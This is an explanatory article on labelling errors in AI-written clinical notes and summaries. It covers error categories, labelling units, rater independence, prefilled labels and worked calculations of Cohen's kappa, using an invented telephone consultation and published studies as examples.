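# Expert consensus and Cohen's kappa in labelling AI-generated clinical errors

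## Reliability, validity and the uses of expert error labels

Language models now write clinical notes, summaries of hospital letters and answers to patients' questions. Some of this text contains errors, and researchers count them by asking clinicians to mark what is wrong. These marks are called expert error labels. Typically, two or more clinicians label the same text. The researchers measure how well the clinicians agree, using a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which accounts for agreement expected by chance, and then settle the differences. They use the resulting reference labels to count errors or to score software that looks for errors.

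Much of the recent work concerns AI scribes, which record and transcribe consultations and draft summaries for patients' records. About 40 per cent of UK GPs say they have used one, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences*. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) includes several accounts from patients who noticed errors that a health professional had missed. In one, the patient caught a misdiagnosis in the summary because they also worked in healthcare. These accounts show that errors occur and that professionals can miss them, but not how often. Healthwatch considers it unclear whether scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians writing their own notes.

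### An invented consultation

A woman telephones her GP about a cough. She says she has had it for ten days, then corrects this to three weeks. She has no fever. She takes 5 mg of amlodipine a day for her blood pressure, and penicillin once made her lips swell. The GP thinks a virus is likely and asks her to ring again in two weeks if she is no better. An AI scribe turns the call into a five-sentence note, and two clinicians, the raters, check it against a transcript. They label each sentence, then judge whether the note leaves out anything important. This gives six units, where a unit is any piece of text that gets one label.

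| Unit | The note | The call | Correct label | Label from both raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cough for three weeks, no fever | Ten days, corrected to three weeks; no fever | No error | Error |
| 2 | Takes amlodipine 10 mg daily | 5 mg daily | Error (wrong dose) | Error |
| 3 | Chest clear on listening with a stethoscope | Nobody examined her | Error (fabricated finding) | Error |
| 4 | Probably viral | The same | No error | No error |
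| 5 | To ring in two weeks if no better | The same | No error | No error |
| 6 | Anything important missing? | Penicillin allergy | Error (omitted allergy) | No error |

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial AI scribes on 142 consultations. Two of the three recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. Failures also clustered in allergy and medication information.

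The scribe's three mistakes in the example are natural errors because they arose in ordinary use. If a researcher had deliberately changed 5 mg to 10 mg in a correct note, the wrong dose would be an injected error. Prevalence is the share of units that contain an error, here three out of six. In real notes it is usually far lower, at least when the unit is a sentence.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

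Raw agreement is the share of units to which two raters gave the same label. In the example it is six out of six, and kappa would also be at its maximum, but two of the six labels are wrong. Both raters read "ten days", missed the correction and marked a true sentence as an error. Both also overlooked the allergy, because no sentence in the note prompts a reader to think of it. Researchers would normally then form consensus labels by keeping a single label for each unit after discussion, voting or further review. That step would change nothing here, because the raters have no disagreement to resolve.

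Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, borrow a distinction from the social sciences between reliability, which is whether a measurement can be repeated, and validity, which is whether it is correct. Agreement between raters is one kind of evidence about reliability. A team could also ask the same rater to label the same text again some weeks later, but few do. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers reporting such a check among more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics.

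Low reliability limits validity, but high reliability does not guarantee it. Suppose every unit has one right label. Whenever two raters disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on 20% of units, their error rates must average at least 10%. Agreement sets no upper limit on their error rates, because both raters may be wrong about any unit on which they agree.

Two trained raters may make the same mistake because they misread the concept in the same way, share a faulty assumption, or follow an ambiguous instruction identically. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from education research. If a team defines "student engagement" as raising hands, its raters can agree almost perfectly and still miss every student who is quietly engaged. Similarly, if a clinical team asks raters to check each sentence of the note against the transcript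 but leaves out the sixth question in the table, two careful raters would never label an omission, however many the scribe made. Measurement theorists would call this a failure of content validity, meaning that the labels do not cover the whole concept, and it would not show up in any agreement statistic.

Agreement also depends on who is labelling and what they are given. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical text, first-pass annotators mostly chose "no error" and mostly agreed on it, while medical experts and fact checkers leaned towards "error" and agreed more often on that. This is partly because the experts and fact checkers saw only sections where something already pointed to an error. Agreement within either group does not prove that its labels were correct. *Beyond Majority Vote* treats the later judgements as another view of the data, not as a final answer.

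### Three uses, and what each needs from the labels

The most direct use of expert error labels is estimating how often a model errs. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, recruited 50 doctors to check 450 notes that GPT-4 had written from primary-care transcripts. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician resolved disagreements. The reviewers found hallucinations (content with no basis in the transcript) in 191 of 12,999 note sentences, or 1.47%. They also marked 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences, or 3.45%, as omitted from the notes.

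An estimated error rate is accurate when the raters' false alarms and misses balance. The two raters in the invented example marked three units as errors, and three units really were errors, so their estimate of prevalence is exactly right. Two of their labels are still wrong, one a false alarm and the other a miss. This balance is luck, and it gets less likely as errors get rarer. If raters wrongly marked only one in a hundred of 12,999 sound sentences, they would produce about 130 false labels, equal to about two thirds of the 191 errors that Asgari and colleagues reported.

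An error rate also means little without its unit and threshold. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, quote published hallucination rates from 1–2% to 42%, but the low figure is a share of sentences and the high one is the share of summaries with at least one hallucinated statement. Fox and colleagues showed how much the threshold can matter when they had a language model review the same 1,295 suspected errors under two instructions. It confirmed 9.3% when told to be strict and 79.0% when told to be lenient. Clinicians have to set a threshold too, though their rates may not vary as widely as the model's.

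Testing an automatic judge, a language model that searches another model's text for errors, requires better labels. Such a judge is usually described by its recall, the share of the real errors that it flags, and its precision, the share of its flags that fall on real errors. In practice, an error counts as real if it is marked in the reference labels. In the invented note, a perfect judge would flag the dose, the stethoscope and the missing allergy. Scored against the two raters' labels, it would get two thirds on both recall and precision, while a judge that repeated both of the raters' mistakes would get 100% on each. Labelling mistakes do not cancel out in these scores, so each label has to be right on its own unit, and the labels have to be complete, or the judge is marked down for finding errors that the raters missed.

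The same caution applies to published figures. In 46 documents labelled by clinicians, Bedi and colleagues' system flagged 88% of the hallucinated sentences the clinicians had identified. That percentage excludes any hallucinations the clinicians overlooked.

Researchers also cannot avoid the labelling by treating existing clinician-written notes as the truth. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, audited 98 such notes from two public collections against the transcripts of the same consultations. All 98 had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Over half of the discrepancies in the first collection were missing facts.

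Because complete labels are so hard to get, many teams plant errors in known places and have clinicians check that these errors are real and clinically important. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether the rubrics used to grade medical answers, which are lists of criteria, detect clinical errors at all. They had a model insert a single error into each answer and leave the rest unchanged. Twelve reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) then compared 117 pairs of original and altered answers, with two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of reviews, the reviewer judged that the error would change diagnosis or management. The two reviewers gave the same verdict on 81 of the 117 pairs (69.2%). By the argument above, if each pair has a right answer, at least 36 of the 234 reviews were wrong.

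Deciding whether a planted error is real can be difficult. Deleting the penicillin allergy from one line of a note does not create an omission if the plan still reads "avoid amoxicillin, allergic". When Fox and colleagues tried to remove facts completely from clinical notes, a panel of models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts. In most of the rejected attempts, the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, or the note no longer read naturally.

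This third use is easier in that reviewers do not have to find every error in the text, but harder in that they must judge whether an error is "clinically important", which depends on the consequences for a patient whose full history they rarely have. The labels also cannot be used to estimate how often models err, because the people who built the benchmark chose the prevalence of errors in it.

### Existence, category and severity

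"The experts agreed" can refer to agreement on at least three things: whether a sentence contains an error, which category the error belongs to, and how severe it is. Both raters may agree that the amlodipine sentence contains an error, but one may label it a contradiction and the other a dosage error. They may also disagree about severity, with one considering it serious to double the dose of a blood-pressure drug and the other pointing out that 10 mg is a common dose.

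Studies are more informative when they report agreement on whether an error exists separately from agreement on its category. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, two senior radiologists labelled reports from two hospitals. Before any consensus discussion, their kappa for whether a report contained an error was 0.783 at one centre and 0.850 at the other, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For the category of error, kappa ranged from 0.816 to 0.985. But the category figures cover only reports in which consensus had already confirmed an error, so they measure agreement on classifying errors and not on the harder task of finding them.

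Severity grading tends to be less reliable unless someone defines the grades in writing. Fox and colleagues found that two language models grading the importance of the same clinical details reached a kappa of only 0.177. With a written rubric, kappa rose to 0.662, but the second comparison used a different pair of models and different details, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to the rubric. A clinician from outside the study later used the rubric to grade 12 findings. Nine of the clinician's grades matched the existing ones exactly, and the other three were one grade away.

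Clinical studies often judge severity by one question. Asgari and colleagues called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and Farrow and colleagues adopted the same test. Severity ratings can reverse the impression given by error counts. Omissions were more common than hallucinations in the GPT-4 notes, but doctors rated 44% of the hallucinations as major, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) also counted omissions, inaccuracies and hallucinations from seven commercial scribes and had doctors rate the severity of the errors separately.

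### The order of work

In a labelling study, researchers first define the error categories and the unit to be labelled. Raters then label the text independently, and the researchers calculate an agreement statistic from these labels before forming consensus labels. Discussion removes disagreements, so a kappa calculated afterwards would mostly measure how thoroughly the raters had discussed the labels. Finally, the researchers check validity, which requires evidence beyond the raters' agreement with each other.

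Teams often stop before that last step. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. Most calculated agreement and tried to raise it. Several said they knew that high agreement does not imply correct labels, but felt they needed the agreement figure for outsiders to accept their data.

In the scribe census by Fox and colleagues, a panel of AI models confirmed 618 errors and rejected thousands of other candidates. Two clinicians then reviewed samples without knowing which items the panel had confirmed. They upheld 32 of 33 confirmed errors, so the panel's precision looks high, though the sample is small. But the researchers had also included 13 candidates that the panel had rated important and then rejected under its strict instructions, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine failures.

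## Defining error categories and collecting independent labels

Two clinicians marking errors in the same AI-written note can notice exactly the same things and still disagree on the labels. They may differ on whether a wrong dose is the same kind of error as an invented examination, where to mark a missing allergy, or whether "hypertension" is an error if the patient only mentioned a tablet for her blood pressure. Researchers try to prevent these disagreements with written categories, a fixed unit of text to label, and rules for borderline cases.

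### Four published schemes

Asgari and colleagues had doctors compare notes with consultation transcripts, and classified errors by their relation to the transcript. They divided hallucinations into fabrications (nothing in the transcript supports the statement), negations (the note denies a clinically relevant fact), causality errors (the note gives a cause that nobody stated) and contextual errors (the note mixes unrelated topics). Of the 191 hallucinated sentences, 82 were fabrications, 56 negations, 33 contextual errors and 20 causality errors. They grouped omissions by what was missing: current issues, past history (including medication and allergies), or information and plan.

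Another approach bases error categories on medical knowledge. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 3,848 clinical texts, each either correct or containing one inserted error. Its five error types come from the most frequent kinds of question in medical board exams: diagnosis, management, treatment, pharmacotherapy (drug treatment) and causal organism. Each type names the medical decision that is wrong. *MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also inserts errors into clinical cases. Its categories, developed with clinicians, include the same five types with fuller definitions, plus laboratory value interpretation, physiology, histology, anatomy and epidemiology.

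Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, also compare the text with its input. They use ten named categories plus "other", most of them varieties of hallucination or omission. Two cover what they call certainty misalignment, where the text overstates or understates urgency, severity or confidence. If the GP says "probably viral" and the note reads "viral", the note adds no new fact but expresses more certainty than the GP did. Physicians also give the whole text one of four risk grades, each tied to an action: no expert review needed, review optional, review required, or rewrite required. Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2026), in *MedVAL-Bench*, describe the resulting dataset, in which 12 physicians labelled 840 model-written texts, some with errors that the models had been instructed to insert.

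The table gives the closest category in each scheme for the three mistakes in the invented telephone consultation.

| Mistake in the note | Asgari and colleagues | Ben Abacha and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | Aali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine 10 mg instead of 5 mg | Fabrication | Pharmacotherapy | Pharmacotherapy | Detail misidentification |
| Chest examination that never happened | Fabrication | None | None | Fabricated claim |
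| Missing penicillin allergy | Omission (past history) | None | None | Missing claim |

A rater would record one error in this note using the exam-based types and three using either of the other schemes. The exam-based types suit texts whose medical conclusions may be wrong, but they fit a scribe's note poorly because it can be medically sensible throughout and still describe things that never happened.

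The source-based schemes have the opposite weakness. In one MedVAL-Bench task, answering patients' questions about medication, the input is only the question, about ten tokens (words or parts of words). Almost every statement in a good answer therefore meets the definition of a fabricated claim, a "claim not present in the input". Aali and colleagues acknowledge that in question answering the input may not contain enough information for a full assessment.

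### Overlap, cause and severity

If every error must get exactly one category, the categories cannot overlap, or there must be a rule for which one takes priority. Ma and colleagues define a treatment error as an inappropriate definitive intervention, whether surgical, procedural or pharmacologic. They define a pharmacotherapy error as a wrong choice of drug, dose, route or timing, so a wrong antibiotic fits both categories. A management error is an unsuitable decision that involves neither drugs nor surgery. Their example is advising observation for a patient with an acute heart attack, which a rater could just as well call a failure to treat. In the English test set, 7.5% of items had the wrong label, and about 60% of these, or roughly 4.5% of the test set, were confusions between management and treatment.

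Researchers can instead allow several labels. In *Can large language models serve as consultants for forensic cause of death*, two forensic experts answered yes or no for each of six hallucination types in every case, so they didn't have to choose between two types that both fit. But the researchers then must measure agreement separately for each type, and they can't add up the types to count errors, since one false sentence may count as both "factually incorrect" and "fabricated".

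Raters can usually see what is wrong with a sentence but not why the software wrote it, so categories named after causes can lead them to guess. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues (2026) used one program to transcribe 31 calls about suspected heart attacks and a language model to summarise the transcripts. The raters listened to the calls and read the summaries but did not have the transcripts, so when one summary misreported a vital sign, they could tell that it was wrong but not which program had introduced the mistake.

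An error's consequences are a matter of judgement too, but raters can record them in a separate severity label. Reiter's blog post *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* gives the example of a summary that wrongly reports vomiting. If it says the patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong care, but the same kind of error about the patient's wife probably does no harm.

Published severity labels are less comparable than they look:

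- Asgari and colleagues go beyond their split into major and minor errors and grade the major ones on a five-step harm scale, adapted from medical-device assessment, which also takes into account how many patients an error could affect.
- Aali and colleagues grade the whole text, so a reader can't tell which of three errors made it "high risk".
- Ma and colleagues do not label severity.
- Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, a benchmark of step-by-step medical reasoning with errors added, assign severity by a formula based on how many steps the error affects and how critical the altered step is to safety. The formula puts 97.3% of the evaluation items in the top two of four grades. As Zheng and colleagues point out, these are not physicians' ratings of harm.

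### Units, omissions and free spans

The doctors in Asgari and colleagues' study marked 1.47% of the sentences in the notes as hallucinated and 3.45% of those in the transcripts as omitted. Because there were almost four times as many transcript sentences as note sentences, the 450 notes had roughly nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, even though the omission rate is only a little over twice the hallucination rate.

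| | Sentences labelled | Share of sentences | Per note | Major, share of sentences | Major, per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 191 of 12,999 in notes | 1.47% | 0.42 | 0.65% | 0.19 |
| Omissions | 1,712 of 49,590 in transcripts | 3.45% | 3.80 | 0.58% | 0.64 |

Per note, doctors marked nine omitted sentences for every hallucinated one. For major errors, hallucinations are slightly more common as a share of sentences, but omissions are more than three times as common per note. Both calculations are correct, but a doctor who signs notes would probably want the per-note figure.

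The overall rates also combine 18 experiments with very different prompts and procedures. In one, clinicians wrote the notes themselves, and another tested whether the model could repair a bad note. One experiment, in which the model first extracted a list of facts, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations, and the team rejected that procedure. So 1.47% is the rate across all the experiments, not the rate for any one scribe.

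Omissions need a different unit because a rater cannot highlight words that aren't there. Asgari's doctors went through the transcript sentence by sentence and asked whether the content was clinically relevant and, if so, whether the note included it. A summary has to leave out most of a conversation, and two doctors can agree that a detail is missing but disagree about whether it mattered. The count also depends on how people talk. If the allergy in the invented call came up like this: "Any allergies?" "Penicillin." "What happened?" "My lips swelled.", one missing fact would count as up to four omitted sentences. Asking one question about the whole note ("Is anything important missing?") avoids this, but then a note with five omissions counts the same as a note with one.

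Larger units also raise the measured rate of hallucinations. *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases* reports the share of cases with at least one hallucinated item. Asgari's notes averaged 29 sentences. If hallucinations occurred at random in 1.47% of sentences, about 35% of notes would contain at least one.

The smallest unit in common use is the atomic claim, a statement that makes a single assertion. "Cough for three weeks, no fever" contains two. In *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models*, a language model split each note into claims and checked them against a reference transcript. A note counted as hallucinated under the strict threshold if any claim lacked support, and under the relaxed threshold if fewer than 95% of its claims had support. The relaxed threshold favours long notes, because a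 note with 20 claims passes with one unsupported claim, while a note with ten fails. With human raters, someone also has to split the notes into claims beforehand so that all raters label the same units.

Even when the labelling units are fixed, one mistake can involve two units. Reiter cites a summary that lists no family history of bowel problems but also records that the patient's father had colon cancer. One of these statements must be wrong, but a rater without the source can't tell which. The instructions must specify whether to label one sentence, both sentences, or the pair as a unit.

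Some studies let raters highlight any stretch of text, known as a free span. This feels natural and locates the error precisely, but it provides no fixed unit for counting correct negatives, the units that both raters judged free of error. A 100-word note contains 5,050 possible stretches of consecutive words. Suppose two raters mark two stretches each and have one in common, agreeing on one error and disagreeing on two. If these fall in three different sentences of a ten-sentence note, the raters also agree that seven sentences are fine, and raw agreement is 80%. If every possible stretch is a unit, they agree that 5,047 stretches are fine, and raw agreement is 99.96%. Kappa depends on the number of correct negatives, so free spans have no single kappa. Researchers can convert the spans to sentence labels afterwards or use a measure that ignores unmarked text.

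### When is an inference an error?

Clinicians often infer things that nobody has said, and so do language models. The study of heart-attack calls defined a hallucination as information that raters could not verify in the recording. One summary mentioned hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver failure, when the doctors on the call had mentioned cirrhosis and an altered mental state but not that diagnosis. In other summaries, the model inferred whether the patient's circulation was stable from the vital signs, or from a description of the patient as pale or sweating. The raters considered such inferences reasonable but still marked them as hallucinations, as the definition required.

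Wrenn and colleagues concluded that their score for freedom from hallucination was a worst case, and suggested rating fabrication and valid inference separately in future. Several summaries contained a more dangerous mistake, listing a drug as given when the referring doctor had only considered it or had it ready. A single score cannot distinguish that mistake from a sound inference.

Eceizabarrena-Matxinandiarena, Frutos-Reoyo and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality*, split ten rehabilitation discharge reports into phrases and labelled each as supported by the clinical notes, as a deduction that a clinician could reasonably make from them, or as a hallucination. Of 1,190 clinical phrases, 234 (19.7%) were deductions and 107 (9.0%) were hallucinations. Two of the ten reports were written by clinicians, and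 these contained 67 of the 107 hallucinations. In the model-written reports, 4.5% of phrases were hallucinations and 22.5% were deductions, so counting deductions as errors would have raised the error rate from 4.5% to 27%.

The choice also changes which system looks best.

| Origin of the report | Phrases | Hallucinations | Hallucinations and deductions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 297 | 22.6% | 33.7% |
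| Model, single prompt | 252 | 6.3% | 28.2% |
| Model, one prompt per section | 488 | 1.4% | 26.6% |
| Model, one prompt per section plus a writing step | 153 | 11.1% | 26.1% |

The third method is about eight times better than the fourth if only hallucinations count as errors, but the two are practically equal if deductions count too. None of these rates is precise, because each row covers only two or three reports. The clinicians' high rate may partly reflect things they knew about their patients but had not written in the notes. Eceizabarrena-Matxinandiarena and colleagues report no kappa for the phrase labels, so it is unclear whether a second rater would have distinguished deductions from hallucinations in the same way.

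### Decision rules and pilot rounds

A decision rule turns such a boundary into questions that every rater answers in the same order. For a note checked against a transcript, it might go like this:

1. Does the transcript state this, in any words? If so, there is no error.
2. Does the transcript state something incompatible with it? If so, label it a contradiction.
3. Do facts in the transcript, together with general medical knowledge, make it true? If so, label it an inference.
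4. Otherwise, label it a fabrication.

In the invented consultation, "amlodipine 10 mg" stops at the second question and "chest clear" at the fourth. "Takes medication for hypertension" stops at the third because the patient said what the tablets were for. A reader commenting on Reiter's post notes that "insulin-dependent" follows from type 1 diabetes but not from type 2.

The wording of the third question can change the label. Cirrhosis and an altered mental state make hepatic encephalopathy likely, but an infection or a drug could also explain the confusion. Under "make it true", the summary's diagnosis is a fabrication. Under the rehabilitation study's looser wording, "reasonably inferable by a clinician", it would probably be a deduction. Researchers can defend either wording, but they have to choose one before labelling starts. The rule above also needs a question about certainty. If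 the GP said "probably viral" and the note says "viral", one rater may answer yes to the first question and another may go on to the fourth.

The right rule also depends on what the text is for. In *Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education*, a model answered questions about scripted patient cases. When the model made up an answer that wasn't in the script, the evaluators counted it as a problematic hallucination only if it was medically unreasonable. In a real patient's record, the same answer would be a fabrication even if it sounded reasonable.

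Gaps like the one about certainty are hard to spot by rereading the rules, so teams run a pilot round. The raters label a small set independently, compare their labels, find out why they differed and rewrite the rules. They should then test the new rules on fresh text, because they already know the agreed answers for the old set. In *My AI is Lying to Me*, a study of complaints in app reviews, researchers refined their categories until kappa reached at least 0.75 on reviews they had all coded. A team can use such a target to decide when to stop revising, but the published agreement figure should come from the main round, because a team that keeps trying until it passes will sometimes pass by luck.

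A pilot also has to be large enough to contain the difficult cases. Wrenn and colleagues used three calls to familiarise their raters with the form and look for ambiguities. In the main study, 7 of 31 summaries (23%) contained an inferred time that nobody had mentioned on the call. At that rate, a three-call pilot has a 46% chance of including no such case, and a ten-call pilot about 7%. Training raters doesn't solve this problem. Asgari's doctors had to take a short course and answer a questionnaire correctly before labelling, which checks that raters understand the rules but not that the rules cover the text.

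### Choosing raters and keeping them apart

The right expert depends on the judgement required. Aali and colleagues gave radiology texts to radiologists and Spanish translations to bilingual doctors. The heart-attack summaries went to second- and third-year internal medicine residents, who often receive such patients and so know what they would want to read. A cardiologist might disagree with them about which missing details matter. Ma and colleagues had language researchers assign the first labels and two clinicians review them. In the perioperative study, the two evaluators had written the patient scripts themselves, so they knew the right answers well but were not independent of the study.

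Measuring agreement requires at least two raters, but with only two it is hard to tell which one is rating unusually. The heart-attack study rotated seven residents through different pairs. Five summaries had much worse agreement than the rest, and the same resident gave the lower average score in four of them. This resident's detailed comments were mostly about missing information, timing errors and inferences. The resident may have been too strict, or the others may have been lenient, a possibility the researchers considered. The disadvantage of rotation is that no pair shared more than two calls, and kappa for individual pairs ranged from −0.23 to 1.

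Raters need to work without seeing each other's labels, or the agreement figure means little. Ideally they also don't know what produced the text. The two physicians who scored overall quality in the rehabilitation study did not know whether a clinician or a model had written each report, or which prompting method the researchers had used. Blinding can fail if one method has a recognisable layout. The residents in the heart-attack study could not see each other's scores, but they knew that a model had written the summaries and what the study hoped to find. Wrenn and colleagues note that this could have biased the scores. A bias that pushed both members of a pair in the same direction would not have lowered their agreement.

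Labelling everything twice, as Asgari's team did, is the safest design and the most expensive. In Zheng and colleagues' study, a second physician independently labelled 1,000 of the 14,982 candidate items, about 7%. All 1,000 came from the one source whose original reasoning was written by experts, while language models wrote the reasoning in the other six. Physicians found faults in 17.7% of the expert-written originals but only 5.3% of the model-written ones, so the two kinds of text differ in ways that could affect agreement. A random sample from all seven sources would have been more informative.

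The size of the double-labelled set should depend on how many errors it is likely to contain. At the rates in Asgari's study, 50 notes would contain about 1,440 sentences, but only about 21 hallucinated ones.

### Prefilled labels

In MedPRMBench, physicians saw the question, the original reasoning, the altered version and the system's list of which steps were wrong. They either accepted that list as their label or supplied a corrected one. For the 1,000 double-labelled items, two physicians reviewed the same proposed list without seeing each other's answers. They agreed on 84.71% of 5,763 steps, with a kappa of 0.691.

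For example, suppose half of all units contain errors and each rater marks half as errors, so chance agreement is 50%. Working unaided, the two raters agree on 75% of units. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50. Now suppose the researchers prefill a label for every unit, marking half as errors. Both raters leave the label as it is on a random 40% of units and check the other 60% as carefully as before. Agreement rises to 0.40 × 100% + 0.60 × 75% = 85%, and kappa rises to (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70, even though neither rater has checked any unit more carefully. If one in ten of the prefilled labels is wrong, both raters now make the same mistake on 4% of all units, and none of these mistakes shows up as a disagreement.

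The calculation also works backwards. The next table shows what an observed agreement of 85% could mean under the same assumptions.

| Units on which both raters just keep the prefilled label | Agreement on the rest | Kappa on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 0.70 |
| 20% | 81% | 0.63 |
| 40% | 75% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 63% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 50% | 0 |

In the last row, the raters' own judgements agree no more often than they would by chance. The effect is weaker if the raters keep the prefilled label on different units. If each keeps it on a separate random 40% of units, and a rater's own judgement matches the prefilled label 75% of the time, agreement rises only to 79% and kappa to 0.58.

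The published figures for MedPRMBench imply a chance agreement of about 50%, so the example is close to the real case. There is evidence that many of the physicians did read before accepting labels, and the example does not show otherwise. The physicians who checked the first round of labels corrected 17.1% of the records. A model trained on physician-reviewed labels also found 6.55 percentage points more of the wrong steps than one trained on unreviewed labels. Its false alarm rate on correct reasoning was 2.1%, compared with 5.6% for the other model, although the test labels had gone through the same review. But a kappa of 0.691 doesn't measure how well these physicians would have agreed without the list.

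An experiment outside medicine suggests that people rely on such suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 crowdworkers to label themes in community conversations, some with a language model's suggestions and some without. Those who saw suggestions were no faster but felt more confident, and they often adopted the suggestions, which changed the overall distribution of labels. Models also appeared to perform better when scored against labels made with this help. Labelling themes is more subjective than identifying a wrong dose, and clinicians who can check a transcript may resist bad suggestions more often. But judging borderline inferences or "clinically relevant" omissions is more like labelling themes.

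The simplest remedy is to collect the human label first. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from text, annotators saw the model's labels only after making their own judgement. The model still helped by catching examples the annotators had missed. A clinical study would calculate kappa from the raters' first labels and use anything they added after seeing the model's suggestions only in the final labels. If prefilling is the only practical option, researchers can leave it out for a random part of the double-labelled set and report agreement with and without it separately.

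## Calculating and reading Cohen's kappa

Two raters who mark errors at random can still agree on most units. If each marks a random 20% of units as errors, both mark the same unit 4% of the time (0.20 × 0.20) and both pass it 64% of the time (0.80 × 0.80), so their raw agreement is 68%. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* includes an example in which two observers agree on 68% of subjects, no more than expected by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far raw agreement exceeds chance agreement.

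### The formula

The statistician Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960. Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, set out the conditions he assumed. Two raters work independently and put every unit into exactly one category. The categories have no order and cover every case, so for error labels "no error" has to be one of them. The raters may use the categories at different rates. The formula is

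κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is raw agreement and p_e is chance agreement. To get p_e, take the share of units that rater A put in a category, multiply it by the share that rater B put there, and add up these products over all the categories. The reasoning is that if A calls 15% of sentences fabricated, and A's labels are unrelated to B's, then A will also call fabricated about 15% of the sentences that B did.

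*Reliability and measurement error*, a textbook chapter from the University of California, San Francisco, describes kappa as how far raw agreement gets from chance agreement towards perfect agreement, as a fraction of the whole distance. If chance agreement is 60% and raw agreement is 90%, kappa is 0.75, because 90 is three quarters of the way from 60 to 100.

The same formula can be written in terms of disagreement:

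1 − κ = (1 − p_o) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa can also be calculated as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so a kappa of 0.75 means that the raters disagreed a quarter as often as they would have by chance. This formula is often quicker for checking someone else's figures.

Kappa is 1 if the raters agree on every unit and 0 if they agree exactly as often as chance predicts. It is negative if they agree less often than that, which may mean that one rater misunderstood the instructions or that there were very few units. It reaches −1 only if both raters split their labels evenly between two categories and disagree on every unit. If both raters give all the units the same label, chance agreement is 100% and kappa is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

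### A hundred sentences

Suppose two clinicians check 100 sentences from AI-written notes against the transcripts. Each clinician labels every sentence "no error", "fabricated" or "contradicted".

| | B: none | B: fabricated | B: contradicted | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: none | 70 | 3 | 2 | 75 |
| A: fabricated | 4 | 9 | 2 | 15 |
| A: contradicted | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| B's total | 75 | 15 | 10 | 100 |

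The agreements lie on the diagonal: 70 + 9 + 6 = 85, so raw agreement is 0.85. Chance agreement comes from the totals.

| Label | Sentences both raters gave it | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 0.75 × 0.75 × 100 = 56.25 |
| Fabricated | 9 | 0.15 × 0.15 × 100 = 2.25 |
| Contradicted | 6 | 0.10 × 0.10 × 100 = 1.00 |
| All three | 85 | 59.5 |

Kappa is (0.85 − 0.595) / (1 − 0.595) = 0.255 / 0.405 = 0.63. Counting disagreements gives the same answer. There were 15 disagreements and chance would have produced 40.5, so kappa is 1 − 15/40.5 = 0.63.

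Almost all of the chance agreement comes from sentences without errors, so when errors are rare, kappa can be low even if the raters agree on most sentences. Kappa also doesn't show what the raters disagreed about. In ten of the 15 disagreements, only one rater saw an error. In the other five, both saw an error but labelled it differently.

### What "chance" assumes

Cohen corrected for chance agreement to account for guessing. McHugh (2012) explains in *Interrater reliability* that raters who don't know the answer will sometimes guess alike, and that a reliability statistic should allow for this. But the correction makes three assumptions, none of which fits two clinicians reading a transcript. According to McHugh, it assumes that raters guess on every unit, at rates similar to their overall totals, and entirely independently.

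Instead of "chance", the UCSF chapter refers to the agreement expected from the marginals, meaning the row and column totals. It illustrates this with jars of jellybeans. For the 100 sentences, rater A would get a jar with 75 green beans, 15 red and 10 yellow, one colour for each label. A would draw a bean for each sentence with closed eyes and label the sentence by its colour. B would do the same with a jar matching B's own totals. On average, they would agree on 59.5 sentences. Kappa measures how much more the raters agreed by reading the sentences than they would have by drawing beans.

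In this thought experiment, the raters already know how many errors to find. In a real study they don't, and it takes some skill for both to conclude that about three quarters of the sentences are sound. Kappa leaves this skill out of its measure of agreement. UCSF accepts this omission as part of the definition and suggests another statistic for anyone who wants to include the skill.

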